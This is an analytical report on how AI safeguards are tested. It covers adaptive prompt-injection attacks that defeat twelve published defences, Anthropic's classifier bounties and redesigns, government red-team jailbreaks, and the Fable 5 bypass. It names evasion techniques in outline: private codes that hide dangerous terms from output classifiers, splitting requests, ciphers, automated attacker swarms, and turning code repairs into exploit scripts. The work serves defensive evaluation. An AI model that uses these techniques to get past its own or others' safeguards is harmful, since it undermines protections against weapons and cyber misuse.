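| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 | 0 → 69 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 | 0 → 81 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 | 0 → 75 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 | 0 → 49 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 | 0 → 56 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 | 0 → 71 |

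Nasr and colleagues say in their main text that attack success rates against the two prompting defences in the table, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, rose from as low as 1 percent with static attacks to above 95 percent with adaptive ones. The 1 percent figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack succeeded 28 percent of the time with Spotlighting and 30 percent without it, so even the static test gave little evidence that Spotlighting helped. On GPT-5 Mini, the search attack succeeded only 47 and 69 percent of the time against the two defences.

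GPT-5 Mini resisted the static attack every time, with each defence and with none. A tester who added PromptGuard and saw no successful attacks would therefore have learned nothing about PromptGuard (in Kaur's terms, a likelihood ratio of 1). But the search attack broke the model in 75 percent of scenarios, both without a defence and with PromptGuard.

Some of the defences did help. Spotlighting cut the search attack's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75 to 47 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the prompting defences add no robustness, although the search ran only once per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs. PIGuard worked best, with attack success rates between 49 and 71 percent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39 percent of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74 percent without a defence.

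The defences outside the table did no better. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded 98 percent of the time against RPO and 100 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, while making the target model do the attacker's task with more than 80 percent accuracy.

Contestants beat all 40 challenges. On the 29 scenarios where both contestants and the search attack were tested, the contestants as a group succeeded every time and the search attack succeeded 69 percent of the time. This comparison favours the contestants because they had many independent tries at each scenario. Only three of them attempted all 29. The best of the three succeeded 75 percent of the time, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

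### Why the first tests misled

Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in the search attack's output. Many successful texts presented the attacker's task as a routine step needed to complete the user's request. Prompt Sandwiching does little against this approach because it only reminds the model of that request. The texts also contain little that a classifier trained on blatant attacks would flag.

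Fixed attack lists miss such failures unless they already include the right text. They also tend to contain attacks that worked on older models, and designers often use similar examples to build the defence. A low attack success rate may then show only that the defence works against the kind of attack its designers had in mind.

General-purpose attack programs can miss a defence's weakness even when they use a lot of computation. GCG, a widely used one, alters a short string of text over 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step, or 256,000 in all. When the search attack succeeded, it typically needed fewer than 100 queries, because it could rewrite the whole text based on the defended system's responses. Many designers also ran the general-purpose programs with little computation.

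Designers who test their own defences also have little incentive to keep attacking once the attack success rate is low, since a low rate helps them publish. Nasr and colleagues think designers are often in the best position to find a defence's weaknesses, and they don't accuse anyone of bad faith. They ask designers to try breaking their defences by hand and to release their code so that others can try too.

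*MINE* (2026), which proposes a new defence against prompt injection, follows part of this advice. Its test assumes an attacker who knows the algorithm and its settings, and it reports attack success rates of 4.8 percent on one set of documents and 23.2 percent on another. This is more informative than replaying old attacks, but the defence's designers also devised the attack, and they planted it in a fixed set of documents instead of letting an attacker keep revising it.

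#### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers had made the same mistake with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Small changes to a picture can make such a program mislabel it, and leading conferences published many defences against this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye and colleagues, 2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) broke such defences with attacks adapted to them. Carlini, who co-wrote both papers and the 2025 retest, says in *yet another broken defense* that he has broken more than 30 published defences.

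According to Nasr and colleagues, image classifiers gained meaningful protection only from training that kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack it included. Image classifiers were also easier to test, because simple programs that needed little computing power found their weaknesses better than people could. No program yet does this reliably for language models, so a thorough test still needs skilled people and costs more.

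### Objections to the retest

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and didn't measure what the attacks cost. They defend this as the convention in computer security, where testers assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence. They argue that a defence doesn't provide real security if a few days of computing can break it.

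A developer choosing a defence still has reason to care how much effort an attack takes, since many attackers will give up if the work is hard enough. The paper's figures suggest that the search attack took little effort. The median number of queries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the defence and model. These medians exclude scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, and they don't account for the risk that a provider would notice dozens of failed attempts and close the account.

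The contest gives some evidence that a breakable defence can still make attacks harder. On one task, 11.1 percent of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, compared with 0.4 percent when MELON protected it. Most of the other defences showed no such drop, and success rates were often higher with them than without them. These rates are rough because contestants chose how often to try and kept submitting after they succeeded, to shorten their text.

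The attackers also had information that outsiders might lack. The search attack received each classifier's confidence score, but someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox can't normally watch the agent read it, though they could practise on their own copy of the product. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the group's attack succeeded 76 percent of the time even without any knowledge of the defence, and 95 percent with full knowledge.

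Another objection is that most of the defences were research prototypes and the group set out to test each one alone, while companies combine several. The results in the MetaSecAlign column partly address this, because every defence there adds a second layer to a model trained to resist injections. The best combination, with PIGuard, reduced the search attack's success rate from 96 to 64 percent. That is a real improvement, but still far above the static attack's success rate of zero against the same pair. Larger combinations, such as the classifiers that Anthropic runs on its own products, need separate tests.

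#### Defences the group left out

The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. The group skipped designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the 14 authors had helped design CaMeL. The omission was reasonable, since such designs suit only some tasks, but it means the retest covers defences that depend on recognising or resisting an attack, and not those that limit what a deceived model can do. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), which sets out a protocol for testing the second kind, describes their resistance to strong adaptive attacks as still unknown.

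*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets. Ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user received it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, a known secret is easier to spot than harmful advice, and the 15,000 attacks were not independent trials.

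#### Replies and repetitions

Sander Schulhoff, who published Prompt Sandwiching in 2024, co-authored the paper that broke it. The designers of the other defences don't appear to have published a rebuttal. Three of the authors' employers sell AI models, and two authors are affiliated with HackAPrompt, which runs prompt-hacking contests. These interests don't obviously explain the result, which also counts against Google's own Model Armor.

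Other researchers have reported similar findings. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared static and adaptive attacks on seven of the same 12 defences, using a small open model. It concludes that a defence chosen for its static results can fail once an attacker optimises against it. The paper also proposes its own defence, which looks better if the others look weak. Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues bypassed all eight prompt-injection defences they tested, with success rates above 50 percent, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

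### The gap in newer models

Static attacks have become even less informative since the retest. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests, each disguised in six static ways, such as ciphers and role-play. These static attacks succeeded in 0.17 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent against Claude Fable 5. An adaptive attack, which explores a tree of prompts and drops the unpromising branches, succeeded on 8.5 percent of the requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 percent against Fable 5. Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which develops the open-source attack tool used in the study and so has an interest in showing that it works.

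Part of this gap comes from the counting. The static rate treats every disguise as a separate attempt, while the adaptive attack gets several tries at each request. But even if each of the 80 successful static attacks on Opus 4.8 broke a different request, they broke at most 1 percent of the requests, about an eighth of the adaptive rate. The rates also depend on how successes are judged. Franco counted a success only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, used a majority of three judges and reported adaptive rates of 11.5 and 6.1 percent.

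An attack could sometimes succeed without adapting. A program that reworded each request once, without feedback, to make it more persuasive succeeded 7.6 percent of the time against the newer Fable 5.1, close to the adaptive attack's 8.8 percent. The same method worked on only 0.4 percent of requests to Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain some of the difference, but a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

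*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compared single prompts with *multi-turn* attacks, in which the attacker can rephrase a request after a refusal. Conley and Chang work at Cisco, which sells security products and may benefit if customers distrust the models' own safeguards. Across 15 closed models, single prompts succeeded 2.2 to 64.9 percent of the time and multi-turn attacks 7.9 to 88.3 percent. Single prompts succeeded about equally often against GPT-5.4 (2.7 percent) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2.2 percent), but multi-turn attacks succeeded 24.7 percent of the time against GPT-5.4 and 11.2 percent against Claude Opus 4.5. In an earlier Cisco test of eight open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, multi-turn success rates were two to ten times as high as single-turn rates.

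Three Amazon models instead failed less often on multi-turn attacks than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34 percent of single prompts but only 7.9 percent of multi-turn attacks, the lowest multi-turn rate of any model tested. A multi-turn test is therefore not simply a harder single-turn test, and a model's result on one doesn't predict its result on the other. Cisco also used different sets of attacks for the two rates, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of conversation alone. It tested the models without the filters that a finished product might add.

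Adaptive attacks go out of date too. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) comes from a Google DeepMind team that includes three people who took part in the 2025 retest. It now counts the retest's search attack among methods that adapt in fairly simple ways and have mostly stopped working on the newest models. Siren, the only adaptive attack program the paper considers openly reproducible, had a very low success rate even against the previous generation of models. Attacks carried over from a public contest also succeed less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But replaying those attacks is a static test, even though people devised them by adapting to a model.

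The group then built a stronger attacker from teams of AI agents. Each team starts with its own strategy, and the agents share notes and a ranking of the best attempts so far. In 100 simulated tasks, the agents tried to make a model take an action unrelated to the user's request. Kurakin and colleagues report that sufficiently capable attackers could do this reliably, even against models that had seemed robust in public tests. They also report that every model's resistance fell substantially as the attacker became more capable. A developer who had tested one of these models only with the methods of 2025 could have accurately reported a low attack success rate and still overestimated the model's safety.

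Most of the actions in this test were harmless, such as logging someone's vital signs during a request to book a tutor. The group chose them so that a model couldn't pass just by recognising danger, but as a result the success rate doesn't measure how often harm would occur. For the Gemini models, the group switched off the protections against prompt injection that operate outside the model.

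## Finding, fixing and retesting: Anthropic's safety classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Most of the defences in the 2025 retest were research prototypes with a short test record. Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, have a much longer one. Outsiders have attacked successive versions since 2024.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its safety classifiers. The developers write a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. A language model without safety training then uses the rules to write large numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, and the developers train the classifiers on these. In the first versions, one classifier read the user's request, and another read Claude's answer as it appeared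 and could stop it partway through.

The testers were mainly looking for a universal jailbreak. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who can't check the answers would need reliable, detailed help with nearly all of them.

### Seven rounds of testing

All the figures in the table below are Anthropic's own. Sharma and colleagues reported the first round. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported the public challenge, and its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reported the work with two government institutes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported the other four rounds.

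| Round | Testers and effort | Top reward | Ordinary traffic refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty on a prototype, 2024 | 183 active testers, about 4,720 hours | $15,000 ($95,000 paid in all) | about 44% | No universal jailbreak |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | 339 people who passed the first question, about 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chat interactions | $20,000 ($55,000 paid in all) | not stated | One universal jailbreak and one borderline case |
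| US and UK institutes, 2025 | not stated | – | not stated | Several universal jailbreaks |
| Bounty on separate input and output classifiers, reported 2026 | 695,000 attempts | $25,000 or more | 0.073% | 13 high-risk jailbreaks, 4 of them universal |
| Bounty on a single "exchange" classifier, reported 2026 | 226,000 attempts | $25,000 or more | 0.038% | 2 high-risk jailbreaks, 1 of them universal |
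| Bounty on a two-stage system, reported 2026 | 569,000 attempts | $35,000 | 0.036% | 5 high-risk jailbreaks, none universal |
| Bounty on the final system, reported 2026 | about 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | $35,000 | 0.050% | 1 high-risk jailbreak, not universal |

The bounty on separate input and output classifiers is probably the invitation-only programme that Anthropic (2025) ran until 18 May 2025, since both tested classifiers protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

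In every bounty, a language model graded the answers against a checklist of technical details. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the average answer from a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak had to get passing answers to all the questions, ten in the first bounty and eight in later ones. Cunningham and colleagues added a lower category, the "high-risk" jailbreak, which needed passing answers to more than five of the eight.

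By a standard close to this lower category, the prototype in the first bounty had about nine high-risk jailbreaks, since nine of the 113 reports had passing answers to more than six of the ten questions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) objected at the time that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still show a worrying gap. Cunningham and colleagues also slightly misquote the earlier definition, saying that a universal jailbreak works on "a majority" of questions, where Sharma and colleagues wrote "the vast majority". By the looser wording, the first bounty would have found universal jailbreaks.

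### The prototype that kept its record

Anthropic received 800 applications for the first bounty and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and newcomers. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The estimate of 4,720 hours has a 90 percent range of 3,242 to 7,417 and relies partly on the testers' own reports, which may be too high. Testers knew how the system was built. For most of the two-month programme, they could also learn which of their answers had passed and resubmit once.

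No tester got the model to answer all ten questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no single report contained more than five such answers, and the best tester reached six by combining several reports. Even these results may overstate the testers' success, because many had exploited the grading by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by drawing out very long answers that accumulated points.

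One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues excluded it because a software error let users receive up to 128 more tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Excluding it is fair when judging whether the classifiers work, but not when judging whether the product is safe, because an attacker could have exploited the bug.

The more serious problem was that the prototype refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell a product that refused so much, and a system that refused everything would pass the same test. The result therefore showed that classifiers could resist a serious attack when set very strictly, but left open whether a usable version could.

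Anthropic then built a less strict version and tested it mainly with attacks prepared in advance. Of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, 86 percent worked on the unguarded model and 4.4 percent on the guarded one. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty attacks against improved classifiers that refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. These classifiers stopped more of the attacks than the prototype had, but Sharma and colleagues warned that no tester had targeted them. The replay was a static test, with a weakness that Nasr and colleagues later documented in tests of other defences.

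### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the new classifiers. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons in sequence. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. The participant with the borderline jailbreak had to change it for some questions and enter parts of the answer to the last question by hand.

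Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) counts as participants only the 339 people who got past the first question, so the number who tried was presumably larger. Anthropic estimates that all four winners needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average.

Anthropic pointed out two ways the challenge was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone making a weapon would have to find out by trying the instructions. This feedback mattered a lot, since the people who solved the sixth question used the grader at least 40 times on it. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fixed gaps as they appeared.

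It also argued that the jailbreaks had made Claude's answers worse. Across the eight questions, the passing answers earned about 69 percent as many points as an unguarded model's. But the safeguards report acknowledges that participants moved on as soon as they passed, so nobody knows how much higher they could have scored. On one question, their answers scored slightly higher than the unguarded model's.

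### What changed between the clean result and the break

The first bounty paid for partial success, while the public challenge offered its advertised prizes only for passing all eight questions, which may have kept the best participants working on a complete solution. More time or money can't explain the different results, because the challenge lasted a week instead of two months, took fewer hours in total and paid out less.

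A laxer standard for each answer does not explain the break either. On seven of the eight questions, the pass mark was stricter than in the first bounty, at more than half of the unguarded model's average score. But a universal jailbreak had to work on eight questions instead of ten, and all eight were about chemical weapons.

The challenge also used less strict classifiers, was open to anyone, and gave unlimited feedback instead of one retry. Because these three changes came together, the published figures can't separate their effects. The obvious explanation, that Anthropic gave up some of the prototype's strength to make it more usable, may well be right, but checking this would require the same testers to attack both versions under the same rules.

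Chance could also account for the difference. If the two versions were equally hard to break, and testers found one universal jailbreak for every 3,700 hours of work on average, they would find none in 4,720 hours about 28 percent of the time. Counting the borderline jailbreak as well lowers this to about 8 percent. The hours are rough estimates, and one tester's hours are not independent of each other, but two months without a universal jailbreak were still weaker evidence than "thousands of hours" suggests.

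Anthropic began to protect Claude Opus 4 with classifiers in May 2025. In the safeguards report it published at the time, it warned that these classifiers might be less robust than those in the earlier tests, because they were smaller and had to refuse fewer harmless requests. The later bounty on separate input and output classifiers gave some support to this warning. Testers found four universal jailbreaks, after an average of 27 hours by their own account.

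### The institutes' attacks and the redesign

In 2025 Anthropic also gave several versions of the classifiers to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that test AI systems. Their testers had much more information than a bounty hunter has. They could read descriptions of the design and known weaknesses, practise on versions of the model without safeguards, and watch the classifiers' scores as they refined an attack. The collaboration lasted months, at times with daily contact.

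The testers found weaknesses both before and after Anthropic released the models. False annotations in a text could switch off detection, a weakness Anthropic says it patched. Other attacks disguised requests with ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces. The testers also built a program that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it became an effective universal one. A universal jailbreak that encoded the whole exchange led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of blocking only that attack.

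Anthropic has not explicitly said that this restructuring produced its next generation of classifiers. But Cunningham and colleagues set out to remove weaknesses that closely match the institutes' findings, and they thank both institutes for testing.

The old design had a structural gap because separate classifiers read requests and answers. An attacker could ask Claude to answer in a private code, for instance by giving dangerous chemicals the names of food ingredients. The answer then looked like a recipe to the output classifier, which did not read the request containing the key to the code. An attacker could also scatter a question through a long piece of computer code, so that no single part of the request looked harmful to the input classifier.

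Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request. It used about 50 percent more computing than the old pair. They reduced the computing needed in two steps. First, they put a small classifier in front of a larger one. When the small classifier flags an exchange, the larger one checks it again, so a false alarm at the first stage doesn't by itself cause a refusal.

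In the final system, the first stage is a *linear probe*, a simple calculation on the numbers that Claude produces internally while it writes. Claude produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computing. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the answer. The combination works better than either the probe or the classifier alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The system needs about one fortieth of the extra computing that the single exchange classifier did.

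### How much stronger is the new generation?

Anthropic announced the final system in January 2026 as its most robust yet, "with no universal jailbreak yet discovered". The bounty figures support part of this claim. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak per 53,000 attempts on the old pair of classifiers, about one per 113,000 on both the exchange classifier and the two-stage system, and one per 198,000 on the final system.

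One jailbreak is not much to base a rate on. If the final system were exactly as weak as the old pair, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four high-risk jailbreaks on average, but there would still be one or none about one time in eight, and no universal jailbreak about a third of the time. The absence of a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic emphasises most, is therefore the weakest part of the evidence. The evidence is firmer for the three newer systems combined, which had eight high-risk jailbreaks in about 993,000 attempts, compared with the 18 or 19 expected at the old rate.

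Changes to the bounty could still explain some of that drop. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Testers then had less reason to report a jailbreak that worked on six questions, though such a jailbreak counts as high-risk. Anthropic also gave testers the old questions and checklists to practise with, which should have made them more effective. Nobody has measured which effect was larger.

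The two-stage system shows how much a clean result can depend on who is testing. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find some, using automated tools and substantial effort. They don't report how the final system fared against such experts, so the evidence for it comes mostly from testers like the bounty participants, who missed the jailbreaks in the previous version.

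The figures for harmless requests also need care. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. But the original figure was an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. The old pair in the later bounty refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The long-run drop is still large. The prototype refused nearly half of all traffic, and after two years of work Anthropic could get a roughly comparable test result without being that strict.

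### Blocking an attack and removing its cause

When a tester reports a jailbreak, the quickest fix is to add that attack and similar examples to the classifier's training data, or to lower the score at which it blocks an answer. The safeguards report says Anthropic can often make such adjustments within one to ten days. An attack that reveals a more basic weakness may require a new design, which takes weeks to months.

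A quick repair can fail because a classifier learns from examples and has no rule that covers every attack of the same kind. After retraining, it may recognise the reported text and close variants but miss the same trick in another language, another cipher or a longer conversation. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording can change the outcome. Retraining alone could not stop the private-code attacks. However many coded answers Anthropic added to the training data, the classifier had to read the request as well as the answer to detect that "flavouring" meant a chemical weapon's ingredient.

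Repairs can also make classifiers block harmless texts, because the developer has to block a wider range of texts to catch variants of an attack. This mostly affects people whose work resembles the attack. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe by itself, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The refusal rate among chemists can therefore be much higher than an overall rate of 0.05 percent.

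A developer who wants to know whether a patch works should therefore test it on variants of the attack and on harmless requests that look similar. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way to test the variants. In its example, a developer patches its safeguards every 24 hours. Jailbreaks are rare in a normal test, so the test gives little evidence about patching. Testers can also run all their prepared questions through a new jailbreak before the next patch, whereas a real attacker, who needs help over weeks, might get only a few answers in that time. Its method is to make many edited versions of each jailbreak that someone finds, give each version to a different tester, and see how far the testers get as the patches arrive.

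Public accounts of patches rarely include such a test. Anthropic's post on the institutes lists what the company repaired but doesn't report how the repaired classifiers performed against variants. Similar doubts apply to later fixes to Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Cunningham and colleagues count the new jailbreaks found against each system but don't report how many old ones worked again.

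*JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) comes closer to showing what happens over time. It simulated users' choices from votes on Jailbreak Chat, a website where people shared jailbreaks. During 2023, one jailbreak after another became popular and displaced the last. The simulated choices show which jailbreaks were popular, but not whether the displaced ones had stopped working or whether any of them worked again after a patch.

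### Two flaws that took a day to fix

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary software errors, which developers can fix much faster. In July 2025, CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and websites on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws the testers found. The testers first thought that other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a prompt injection that hijacked the agent, and this attack worked about half the time. It could let an attacker control the computer the agent was using in that session and pose as the user on websites where the user was logged in.

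OpenAI was able to fix the problem within one business day because an attack made of several steps fails if the developer blocks any one of them, and the software errors were steps that programmers could find and correct. A tester can then rerun the attack and see clearly whether it still works. Anthropic's 128-token error was the same type of flaw.

The fix did not make agents immune to hijacking, the step that depends on the model's judgement. In December 2025, OpenAI was still running a program that attacks the agent in its Atlas browser to find flaws it can patch. The title of its post, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), suggests that OpenAI does not expect to finish. New combinations also keep appearing. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Zenity had found a way to set up a hidden agent that took orders by email and sent the results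 back to the attacker. Zenity told OpenAI about it on 4 June, and OpenAI had fixed it by 8 June.

A fast fix is good evidence that a company responds well to reports, but much weaker evidence of how many similar flaws remain. OpenAI's repair took one day and Anthropic's took weeks or months, but these were different kinds of repair.

### Does breaking and fixing raise the attacker's cost?

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft argue that repeated rounds of attack and repair are worthwhile because they make attacks more expensive. Anthropic's record is one of the few that can be used to test this claim.

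The argument holds up fairly well if we measure difficulty by how rarely attempts succeed, with the reservations above about small numbers. But the hours that successful attackers needed did not rise steadily. The four winners of the public challenge averaged about 50 hours each. Universal jailbreaks took 27 hours on average against the later pair of classifiers, and the only one that bounty testers found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk jailbreaks that were not universal took about 33 hours on average against the two-stage system, and the only one against the final system took 30. These last two figures are harder to compare with the others because they are for less complete attacks. A skilled person who does succeed still seems to need a week or two of full-time work.

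That is a large improvement on the situation before classifiers, when, according to the safeguards report, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. It is less impressive against the attackers Anthropic has in mind, since the report describes them as likely to spend weeks or months on a weapon. The hours also come only from testers who succeeded. An attacker can't know in advance whether they will succeed, so their expected time is higher than 30 or 50 hours.

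Disguising a request can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly in plain text, but only 32.3 and 49 percent under two jailbreaks. The difference between the two jailbreaks worried Cunningham and colleagues, because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces the model's capability less.

Developing an attack also risks detection. From May 2025, AISI repeatedly tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse and filed more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI then fixed problems in its software, account enforcement and classifiers. By the end, according to OpenAI, finding a universal attack required sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers. An ordinary user would probably have been banned before finding such an attack, although a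 patient attacker can open more accounts.

Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum avoids almost all the difficulty of discovering it, and Anthropic considers publicly available universal jailbreaks the most important threat. For preventing copying, the hours spent finding a jailbreak matter less than how soon the developer notices it and whether the patch also stops its variants. This is why Anthropic pays for reports and hires firms to watch forums and black markets. The bounties measured how hard it was to find a jailbreak, but not how long one would keep working once it was public.

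## Claude Fable 5: thousands of hours of testing and a bypass within days

In June 2026, Anthropic used the same kind of classifier against cyberattacks. Its newest model was better than any of its earlier ones at finding weaknesses in software and writing *exploits*, programs that use a weakness to break in. Anthropic released the model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5 has the same weights but strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic released it to everyone on 9 June. Three days later the US government restricted both versions, because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards.

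The cyber safeguards closely resemble the final system from the weapons bounties, with a probe that passes suspicious traffic to a separate classifier. When the safeguards flag a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, usually answers it instead.

### A large test, mostly of another model

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the pre-launch tests. Most testers worked from a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a vulnerability, writing ransomware or taking over a target system. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill. A *task-specific* jailbreak gets the model to complete only one such task.

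The table combines the system card's results with two more precise percentages from SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*.

| Testers | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two task-specific ones |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
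| AISI, the UK institute | Fable 5, launch version | a few hours, then about two days | Jailbreak for single questions, later for some steps of longer attacks |
| Anthropic's attack program | Fable 5 | up to 400 turns per run | 5.4% of short tasks completed, against 56.6% on Opus 4.8 |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about five days on each of two methods | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
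| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | about 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | not stated | No task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5, launch version | 30 published jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single requests |

The figure of "thousands of hours" comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and covers work by the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's staff. The system card doesn't break down this total.

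About 98 percent of the attempts in the two bounties targeted Opus 4.8. Its safeguards used the same classifier as Fable 5's but a different probe, because a probe has to be trained on the model it reads. Anthropic acknowledges this difference and other limits. Participants couldn't run highly automated attacks, and after a block they couldn't return to an earlier point in the conversation. Anthropic's own attack program could go back and split a task into smaller pieces as a real attacker might.

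The private bounty did target Fable 5, but it was too small to add much evidence. If a submission counts the same as an attempt, then at the public bounty's success rate, there would be a 96 percent chance of seeing no jailbreaks in 2,000 submissions. Even if Fable 5 had been 25 times easier to break, there would still have been more than a one-in-three chance that testers found none.

The search for a universal jailbreak was also shorter than the figure of 100,000 attempts makes it sound. In Anthropic's 2025 public challenge on chemical weapons, testers found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of work. At that rate, a 1,000-hour search would find none about three times in four. This is only a rough guide, because cyber tasks may be easier or harder to unlock than chemistry questions.

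Two of the tests on the launch version reached opposite results. The unnamed partner found that Fable 5 answered none of its harmful requests, with or without 30 published jailbreaks, and called the model's safeguards the most robust it had tested. AISI developed its own attack and within a few hours got answers to offensive questions, including ones about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In about two more days it extended the attack to longer tasks, where the model sometimes took several malicious steps but didn't reliably finish. AISI was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model. AISI warned against using the time it needed to measure the safeguards' strength, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to long tasks.

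Trajectory Labs also tried Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which AISI developed in February 2026, but found no universal jailbreak with it. The think tank CNAS (2026), in its analysis of the Fable 5 affair, presents the method as a sign that stronger attacks on closed models were coming. Trajectory Labs produced its Firefox exploit with a different attack, which it had built against an earlier version of the safeguards and then spent five days adapting to the launch version.

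### Amazon's report and the suspension

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. The Amazon researchers' paper was not public in mid-June, but Anthropic had shown it to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code with vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked. In several manual steps, the researchers turned its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

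Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case the model wrote code showing how a vulnerability could be exploited. Moussouris may be describing the same code, since a script can test a repair by trying to trigger the original flaw.

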